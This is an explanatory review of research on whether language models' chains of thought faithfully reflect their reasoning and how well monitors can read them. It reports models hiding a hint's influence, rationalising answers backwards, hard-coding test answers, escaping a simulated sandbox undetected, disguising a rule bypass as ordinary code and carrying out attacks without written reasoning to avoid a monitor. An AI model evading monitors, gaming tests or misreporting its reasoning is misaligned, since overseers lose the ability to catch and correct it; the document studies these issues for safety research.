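Instructing models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped their answer narrowed the gap in UAR between the routes on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. More reasoning effort reduced unverbalized adoption in the GPT-OSS models but made almost no difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

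FACE-Eval gives weaker evidence that a cue influenced the model than a switch to a planted wrong answer does. Gema and colleagues count a case only if the model gave no firm view without the cue, but a model that takes a side on a second attempt will sometimes agree with the user even if the cue had no effect.

### Edits to the chain

Another approach is to change the chain and keep the question the same. Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains per question, each about four sentences long. They then cut the chains short at different points, reworded them, replaced them with dots, or inserted mistakes.

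In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The model had to work out what share of all "Huhulians" own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. Its chain of thought multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain and had the model continue, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

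How often this happened varied widely between tests. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the chain.

| Test | Cutting the chain short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
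| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model's answer was nearly always fixed before it wrote any reasoning. However, greater dependence on the chain of thought did not reliably mean greater gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

The other two edits were rewording the chain and replacing it with dots. Rewording should lower accuracy if the model hides a code in its choice of words, but it barely did. The dots tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. They gave no benefit, although some newer models do gain from filler.

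Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. However, they measured how much a model relies on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. A large model might multiply 30% by 24% in a single pass and then write out the same multiplication, which would be an accurate account even though the model didn't need to write it. Conversely, a model with a private code could depend on every word of a chain whose ordinary meaning was false. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* credits the blogger nostalgebraist with the general point that a chain can be faithful without the answer depending only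 on it, and that such dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

Some evidence supports distinguishing chains of thought that don't change the answer from unfaithful ones. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without a chain mostly on questions where the model had a strong prior belief, while unfaithful chains were more common where its belief was weak.

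Newer work still confuses whether a chain is necessary with whether it is faithful. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked recent models to answer 100 grade-school maths problems with and without a chain, and scored a chain as faithful if the two answers differed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27. A model that gives the same answers without a chain scores zero on this measure, even if its chains accurately describe its reasoning. Mehta concedes that the test measures whether the model needs the chain, not whether the chain influences the answer.

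In the same experiment, Claude's score rose to 0.891 when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. The score is an average over individual chains, so sampling more of them in the same way shouldn't change it much. The increase probably comes from the measurement rather than the model's reasoning.

The effect of an edit also depends on its position in the chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Young, 2026) describes corrupting steps at different points and finding that the text's influence on the answer weakened somewhere between 70% and 85% of the way through. A test that alters only late steps would therefore understate how much the model used its chain.

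### Opposite questions

Tests with planted hints and doctored chains are artificial, so they may not show whether chains mislead when nobody interferes. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) by looking for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. They asked 15 models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", using 4,834 pairs of questions about topics such as places and films. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

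When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it no longer used the hemispheres, argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Either chain of thought could seem plausible on its own, but no single rule for comparing the two places produces both.

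Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. A much larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly, because it invented reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer.

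The order of the names may change which facts the model recalls. This might explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since in a median of 52% of them the model changed its facts without switching its argument. It can't explain another 18%, in which the model kept the facts and changed the argument. Probes could also partly predict the model's lean towards yes or no from its activations before the chain began. Stricter filtering of ambiguous questions lowered the range of rates of unfaithful pairs from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could account for the lowest rates.

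Checking a model's answers for contradictions misses any hidden rule that the model applies consistently. For example, a model that always picked the more famous river as the longer one would never contradict itself, whatever reasoning it wrote.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which n the equation 2a<sup>n</sup> + 3b<sup>n</sup> = 4c<sup>n</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n above 1, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid.

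The chain is certainly a bad proof, but calling it unfaithful assumes that something other than the bad step led the model to its answer. If the model reached its answer through the bad step, the chain would be faithful but wrong. The separate chat makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In all three pairs of models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than its ordinary counterpart.

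### A trace of backward reasoning

Unlike these methods, the feature tracing that Lindsey and colleagues applied to the Dallas prompt examines the model's internal computation. They also used it when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute such a cosine internally, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 gives 4.

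The written steps give the cosine as 0.8 and multiply it by 5 to get 4, the same result as the user's. The trace shows that the model worked backwards, using the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to find the cosine that would give that answer. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, which the model can compute, the trace matched the written steps.

This is the most direct evidence of an unfaithful chain so far, because it identifies both the step that is false and its real source. It also covers only a handful of prompts on one small model, so it can establish that backward reasoning happens but not how often. (The same study includes a false account of addition, which the model gave when asked afterwards and which is therefore a self-report.)

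### One set of chains, several scores

Someone or something has to decide whether a chain mentions a hint, and the choice makes a large difference. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 chains from *Lie to Me* and scored them in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns found the hint in 74.4% of the chains. Adding a vote by three language models on the chains that matched no pattern raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every chain by itself, gave the 69.7% in *Lie to Me*. The gap between the last two rates depended heavily on the hint:

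| Hint | Patterns plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's key | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In a typical disputed chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, writes that it will analyze the question carefully, and then also arrives at B. The patterns match the word "professor", so they count the chain as faithful. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the chain doesn't give the hint as a reason for the answer. Young finds both readings defensible. The stricter one fits the definition of faithfulness better, though, because the cases were chosen so that the model had picked another option until it saw the hint. A chain that presents B as an independent finding therefore misdescribes what happened. The looser reading might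 be enough for a person checking the model's work, since any mention of the professor raises the suspicion that the hint influenced the answer.

The choice of judge also changes the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 by patterns and vote but seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the rankings as stable, but their correlation of 0.67 is hard to reconcile with that description. No person labelled the chains, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

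FACE-Eval has a milder form of the same weakness. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave every model a higher VCR than the main judge did, although the differences between messages and tools remained. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reuses FACE-Eval and tells the judge to answer "not verbalised" whenever it is unsure, which lowers the rate.

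Researchers can test faithfulness by editing the chain of thought and measuring how much the answer changes, without having to judge what the text means. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the edits from Lanham and colleagues to questions in languages with varying amounts of training text, and measures their effects in three ways. On knowledge questions, inserted mistakes and rewording affected answers more in languages with less training text under all three measures. With filler, the trend was statistically significant only when measured by the change in the answer's log probability.

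Comparisons within one study that uses the same judge and hints throughout are much more informative than comparisons of percentages between studies.

### From a missing hint to an untrustworthy chain

These results often serve as premises in a broader argument:

1. A hint changed the model's answer.
2. The chain doesn't mention the hint.
3. So the chain leaves out something that affected the answer.
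4. So the reasoning in the chain did not produce the answer.
5. So chains of thought can't be trusted as evidence of why models act as they do.

There is good evidence that models sometimes leave a hint's influence out of their written reasoning. Asking each question with and without the hint makes its influence fairly clear, and every judge Young tried found more than 1,700 chains in which the model did not acknowledge it.

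The weak step is inferring that the reasoning in a chain did not produce the answer because the chain leaves something out. Suppose a model rules out two of four options by sound written reasoning, can't decide between the other two, and chooses the one the professor suggested. The chain is incomplete, but its reasoning still eliminated half the options. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint. The inference does hold in some cases. It holds for the cosine calculation, and probably for models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints, because there the hint may well have been most of the reason for the answer.

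The last step also generalises from an unusual kind of task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its chain may contribute little to the answer. A common reply is that harder tasks force a model to do its actual reasoning in the text. The much lower rates from Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that ordinary questions produce fewer misleading chains than planted hints do. However, the researchers count contradictory pairs under strict thresholds, so their rates are not directly comparable with the 25% for Claude.

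Even if these objections are right, a chain with no sign of a bad reason is weak evidence that there was none if chains regularly omit things that changed the answer. A bad reason that does appear deserves much more weight. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore consider chains more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends continuing to use chains for communication, but checking them against the model's internals before relying on them as explanations. A low faithfulness score doesn't determine how much misbehaviour a reader can catch from incomplete chains, which is a question of monitorability.

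## When a model must write its steps down

Most hints in faithfulness tests take no work to use. If a question's metadata gives the answer as C, the model can choose C at once and then write any argument for it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried hints that do take work to use.

Written reasoning can do two jobs. A chain of thought is a rationalisation when the model has already settled on an answer and the text only justifies it, so the text can leave out the real cause of the answer. It is a computation when the model can't reach the answer in one forward pass and has to write down intermediate results for later passes to use. Without those steps, the model gets stuck. A chain of thought is called necessary when the model can't do the task without it, and the hope is that this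 is true of the most dangerous things a model might do.

### Hints that take work to use

Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models graduate-level science questions with no hint, an easy hint, or a hard hint that needed arithmetic. A typical hard hint gives the correct answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C.

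The models chose the hinted option more often with easy hints than with no hint, and often didn't mention why. Hard hints made little difference to how often they chose it, and when they did follow one, they wrote out the sum.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test in August 2025 (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*). When a hint was too complex for the model to use without writing out steps, the chains almost always showed the model using it. METR also found that a second model could usually detect from a chain whether the first had used the hint, even when the chain misrepresented the hint's role.

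Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the Google DeepMind experiment on 11 models from six families. Each model got 60 questions that it could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, so a switch to the hinted wrong option probably meant it had used the hint. With easy hints, every model followed the hint without mentioning it more often than it would have picked that option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hard hints, the largest excess was 5 points.

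Part of that drop may have occurred because the models could already answer these questions and so had little reason to work out (X + D) mod 4. Dhoot concedes that the experiment can't show whether a model ignored a hard hint because it couldn't decode it or because it was less inclined to. The models that did follow hard hints did so openly, which is better evidence for the necessity effect than the low rate of following them.

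Dhoot also measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint when it can write first, minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. With written reasoning, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint, so the differences in necessity came from how accurate each model was without it. Most models had to write to multiply two large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Almost all could solve small logic puzzles without writing, but OLMo3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B couldn't. Necessity therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so a safety argument based on it has to be made separately for each model.

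The models also concealed less than they could have. Dhoot found that concealment stayed below 30% for every pairing of model and hint, including the hints that a model could have decoded without writing anything. This helps anyone reading the chains today, but the models' tendency to disclose is weaker protection than an inability to conceal would be, because training can remove that tendency.

### The argument from necessity

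People who defend reading chains of thought as a safety measure often rely on an argument like this:

1. Seriously harmful acts take long serial reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the one before.
2. A model can do long serial reasoning only by writing it down.
3. What the model writes keeps its ordinary meaning.
4. So a reader of the text can see the harmful act coming.

Some harms take more reasoning than others. An agent would have a lot to work out if it wanted to copy itself to an outside server and stay hidden for a month, but leaving a security flaw in a program might take no more thought than writing the program. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Even at the highest reasoning settings, Astra carried out some successful attacks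 by issuing commands without writing any chain of thought. However, OpenAI had chosen the target, so the model didn't have to form a plan. In a separate sabotage test, Astra was particularly good at getting past a chain-of-thought monitor when it had step-by-step instructions, which suggests that planning is the part that tends to need written reasoning.

AISI has found something similar with escapes from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated operations. Because the monitor read only the model's actions, this wasn't a test of reading the chain of thought, but it shows that some worrying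 acts are simple enough for a monitor to miss.

The claim that long serial reasoning must go through text is well supported for a standard transformer, because information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through a written token. But a single forward pass can perform thousands of elementary operations in sequence, and a model may use a parallel method for a task that looks serial, just as a circuit can compute the carries in a sum in parallel. An agent can also write an intermediate result outside its chain of thought, in a file, a code comment or a command, and read it back later, so a monitor has to see the agent's actions too.

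In a test close to the argument's central case, OpenAI gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol a software task and, privately, a maths problem whose numerical answer they had to hide in the code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so the model couldn't solve them without writing down its steps. Sol almost completely failed some problems it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside text about something else.

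This strongly supports necessity, but OpenAI told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, and a calculation about Latin squares stands out in the middle of software work. The reasoning behind sabotage would be about the same software as the honest work, so it could be much harder to pick out.

AISI found that Astra writes its chain of thought in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People can generally follow it, but it contains more unclear phrases, and AISI has preliminary evidence that the problem gets worse in the later turns of a long task. Dhoot points out that a model could need its chain of thought and still write it in a form no outside reader can decode, and that none of the hint tests check for this.

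Reasoning written in plain English can still mislead the reader. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, Astra tended to describe a trick for getting around the rules as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly called it a bypass. The monitor sometimes failed to recognise the trick, even though all the steps were in the text.

So the argument is strongest for long plans that the model has to devise itself and that look different from its assigned work. It gives little assurance against harmful acts that are short or familiar to the model.

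### When the answer comes before the reasoning

The hint experiments use a model's behaviour to judge whether its chain of thought is a rationalisation or a computation. Boppana and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this distinction in activations, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its chain of thought, and compared the probes with a monitor that read the text written so far. They also cut chains short and made the model answer immediately.

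On MMLU questions, many of which only require recalling a fact, the probes could predict the final answer long before the monitor could identify it from the text. Meanwhile, the model's text still read as if the answer were undecided. The gap was much smaller on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, where the model seemed to work out its answer as it wrote. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

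"Theater" is a somewhat unkind word for this, because a model that settles on an answer early may keep writing to check it. In reinforcement learning, a reward for correct answers also gives the model little reason to stop. Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or wrote that they had realised something almost only in chains where the probes showed a large shift in which answer the model favoured. Those passages, at least, seem to accompany a real change of mind.

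Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the other direction, from the text to the answer. They took chains that had led to a correct answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model carry on from there. This is stricter than showing the model an altered chain and asking for the answer in a new turn, where it could start again from the question. Most of the data come from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with 21,238 continuations on three sets of questions.

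| Questions | Accuracy before tampering | Ignored the mistake | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable. Rewording the instructions to the judging model raised the share of recoveries that counted as ignoring the mistake from 4% to 89%. By contrast, two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on which ones followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

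The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the text. The maths problems had altered numbers or operations and the others had false statements, so Jia and Mu tried the missing combinations. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on hard arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. False statements led to one only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to the task rather than the kind of mistake. That may be too strong, since false statements led to wrong answers only about a fifth of the time on the computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, well below the rate for altered numbers.

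However, a model can follow a mistake in the text without having needed the text to answer. Among MMLU subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts", a set of questions about things like world statistics, which don't take many steps to answer. The model probably hasn't learned these facts reliably, so a confident false sentence changes its answer. A chain can therefore matter on difficult questions either because one pass is too short for the work, which the necessity argument depends on, or because the model hasn't learned the answer and the text easily changes its output.

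The study's reasoning model, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, consistently followed mistakes less often. A model that checks its work will seem to depend less on any one line, even if it depends heavily on the whole chain.

Probes on Gemma's activations could predict fairly well whether it would ignore, correct or follow a mistake, but changing the outcome was much harder. Jia and Mu added a single direction from the probe to the activations in 11,556 runs, and this never reliably changed which of the three the model did. A combination of eight directions corrected the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the mistake.

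### How much a model can do without writing

As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing down their steps. Researchers track this with the no-CoT time horizon. They give a model tasks with no room for written reasoning, estimate how long each would take a person, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition maths without chain of thought, and finds that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The horizon is measured by how long a typical contestant would need, which Opus 4.5 itself estimated. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include coding and general knowledge.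 It estimates a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of about a year.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. AISI measured its horizon on maths problems at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that the figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. In December, AISI's researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 gives the December estimate as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested before it.

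At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 30 should have taken more than three years. Redwood's collaborators had in fact forecast a horizon of 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. When they ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks, for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so their method no longer worked properly. The method fits a curve of roughly this form:

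$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here p is the chance of success after a correction for guessing, t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The data included few tasks that Astra couldn't do, so they hardly constrained h. The fit gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had no upper limit. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

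A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks, and that it might well complete half of those that take two to four hours. The objection seems right because the upper end of the range, unlike the lower end of about 8 minutes, comes mostly from the assumption of a zero score.

The curve is also very flat. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's success rate falls to 80% for tasks that take a person only a minute and a half, but it would still be about 20% for tasks of four hours. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 19 minutes of work in its head. Its skill is uneven too, as a comparison with GPT-5.5 shows, with neither model writing any reasoning:

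| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Filler still helps Astra, whose score rose by another 12 points when the team had it read the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem. A test that omits filler therefore understates what the model can do without writing its steps down.

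Commenters on the estimate disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions to try first, and that a model can repeat this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project, if companies are reasonably competent. Repetition helps a model less than it would help a person, because a standard transformer can't link its silent thoughts into one long chain of reasoning without writing. But a model may not need such a chain if it can act on each short thought.

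### Why better prediction means less writing

Part of the growth comes from ordinary progress in pretraining. Developers measure that progress by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

N is the number of tokens in a text, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A model that assigned each token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

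Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data mostly affect how well a model controls its chain of thought. They call the ability to reason without a chain of thought an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains as they scale up.

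A natural explanation for the link with perplexity is that pretraining text often gives a result without the working. To predict the 8 that follows "478 + 325 =", a model has to do the whole addition in one pass. Getting better at prediction therefore partly means getting better at computing without written steps.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link and called on all leading companies to publish how the two measures relate in their models, as OpenAI has. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, adds that the analysis included 25 open-weight models, with perplexity measured on one team's internal code, documents and messages. Private text is a sensible choice, since the models are unlikely to have trained on it.

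### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

A change of architecture can raise no-CoT capability more directly, by letting a model take more steps before it writes a token. A typical looped transformer works like this:

1. The tokens pass through the first few layers as usual.
2. A block of middle layers processes every token's residual stream.
3. The program feeds the results back into the same block, which can now build on what it computed the first time. It does this a set number of times.
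4. The last few layers run once and produce the next token as usual.

The 60-layer model has an opaque serial depth of 4,860 by the rule of thumb from Sheffield and colleagues. If its middle 40 layers run three times, the text passes through 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 layers, and the depth rises to 11,340 without adding parameters. Hashim notes that this is commercially appealing because a company can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

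In latent reasoning, the model's final vector becomes the next input instead of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, but a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry far more, and nobody can read it. The model can also repeat this step without limit. After 500 steps, a 60-layer model has run 30,000 layers in sequence without writing anything down. Researchers call reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand "neuralese".

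The argument that long serial reasoning must pass through text still holds for a looped model with a fixed number of loops. The model does more serial computation per token, but it has to write a token at the end of each pass. The argument fails for a model that reasons in vectors throughout, because that model doesn't have to write anything until its answer.

### The dispute over Astra

The press report that Astra is a looped transformer set off an argument about what had made it so much better at silent reasoning. Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Hashim reports that the size of the change didn't matter to some critics, who think no company should trade any monitorability for performance. Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" that might start a race towards models nobody can monitor, but he didn't deny that Astra uses loops. A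 year earlier, people on both sides had signed the same position paper, which called the chance to monitor chains of thought new and fragile (TNW, 2026).

Accounts differ on whether Astra follows the trend in perplexity or sits well above it because of its architecture. The answer depends largely on which models the trend line includes. According to Barlark's summary, OpenAI's line includes Astra, which makes Astra look normal. When draganover fitted the line without it, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above on another. The exact size of these gaps means little, because it depends on how closely a handful of earlier models happen to fit a line, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that both results are above the trend.

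The pattern of Astra's gains also fits extra depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* identifies tasks that need serial reasoning as the ones where Astra clearly improved, and Astra can follow a chain of ten look-ups without a mistake. Contamination would be more likely to help with published exam questions than with these tasks. But the puzzle results don't fit extra depth as well, because Sudoku requires highly serial reasoning and Astra barely improved on it.

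Pachocki says Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but the extra depth could still have a large effect. A model fails nearly every time at a task that needs slightly more steps than it can take, so a modest increase in depth can let it succeed at many such tasks. Doubling the depth could therefore much more than double the time horizon. To separate the effect of the loops from other causes, someone would have to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare them at equal perplexity. Only a company with OpenAI's resources could do this at Astra's scale.

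If loops caused most of the jump, developers could keep chains of thought informative for longer by agreeing not to use loops. If better prediction caused it, they would have to limit pretraining itself, which would be a much bigger sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *astra is hard to monitor* (2026), thinks it very likely that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring won't be able to do what developers now rely on it for.

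## Monitorability of written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads what a model writes before acting and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, have the model try again or pass the case to a person. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. The property is often misconduct, such as cheating on a coding test, but it can be harmless, such as which theorem the model used in a proof.

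OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises a longer paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, treats monitorability as a property of both the model and the monitor. A model that writes vaguely is harder to monitor, but a more capable monitor can extract more information from the same text. A model can also be easy to monitor for one property and nearly impossible to monitor for another, so any single monitorability score for a model is an average that depends on the choice of tests and monitor.

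### Incomplete chains and uninformative ones

Suppose a coding agent can't get its program to pass the tests. It writes "The tests only use five inputs, so I'll return the five expected answers", and does that. A comment in one of the files gave it the idea, but the chain doesn't mention the comment. The chain is therefore unfaithful by the standard of the hint experiments, though a monitor reading it for signs of cheating would still catch the agent.

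A second agent writes, "I'll simplify the lookup function and run the tests again. They all pass now." This is all true, but the simplified function is just a list of five stored answers, and someone who reads only the chain of thought cannot tell.

The second chain lacks what Meek and colleagues call verbosity in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025). A chain has verbosity if it lists every factor needed to solve the task. The word is unfortunate, since a long-winded chain can still leave out the factor that matters. They combined verbosity with a hint-based measure of faithfulness and found that models could look faithful but still be hard to monitor because their chains left out key factors.

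In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the chain, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model assigns the scores using a published prompt. The leading models they tested scored well. The method works on any existing chain, so a developer can easily use it to compare versions of a model.

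The scorer has no information about how the model got its answer. A model that accepted a professor's answer and then wrote a complete argument for it could get full marks for coverage. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a measure of default behaviour, to use alongside tests on models trying to mislead.

### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI. It gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. A transformer has to write down any long enough series of steps (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to (propensity).

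Researchers already had many examples of written reasoning revealing useful information about a model's behavior. Models that exploited a flaw in their scoring often wrote something like "Let's hack" first. An agent tricked by text on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Chains of thought had also shown that a model had detected that it was being tested, or that it had failed a task because of a bug in the test software. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the outcome, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for writing such things in its reasoning, though training does penalize them in a final answer.

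Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a task, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. The rest, which may include the incriminating part, can stay in the activations. They also couldn't say how many of the monitoring successes so far came from this need and how many from a tendency to reason in writing, which a model might lose once it detects that its reasoning is being read. They consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, they don't count a chain of thought with no signs of misbehavior as strong evidence of safety.

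"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards (the safety reports that come with a new model), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability drops during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But the paper also allows developers to accept lower monitorability in some cases, such as when a small loss brings a dramatic gain in alignment. It sets no minimum score, so a developer could follow all these recommendations and still release a model that is much harder to monitor than the last one.

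### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, the experimenters check the monitor's verdict against evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from its chain of thought.

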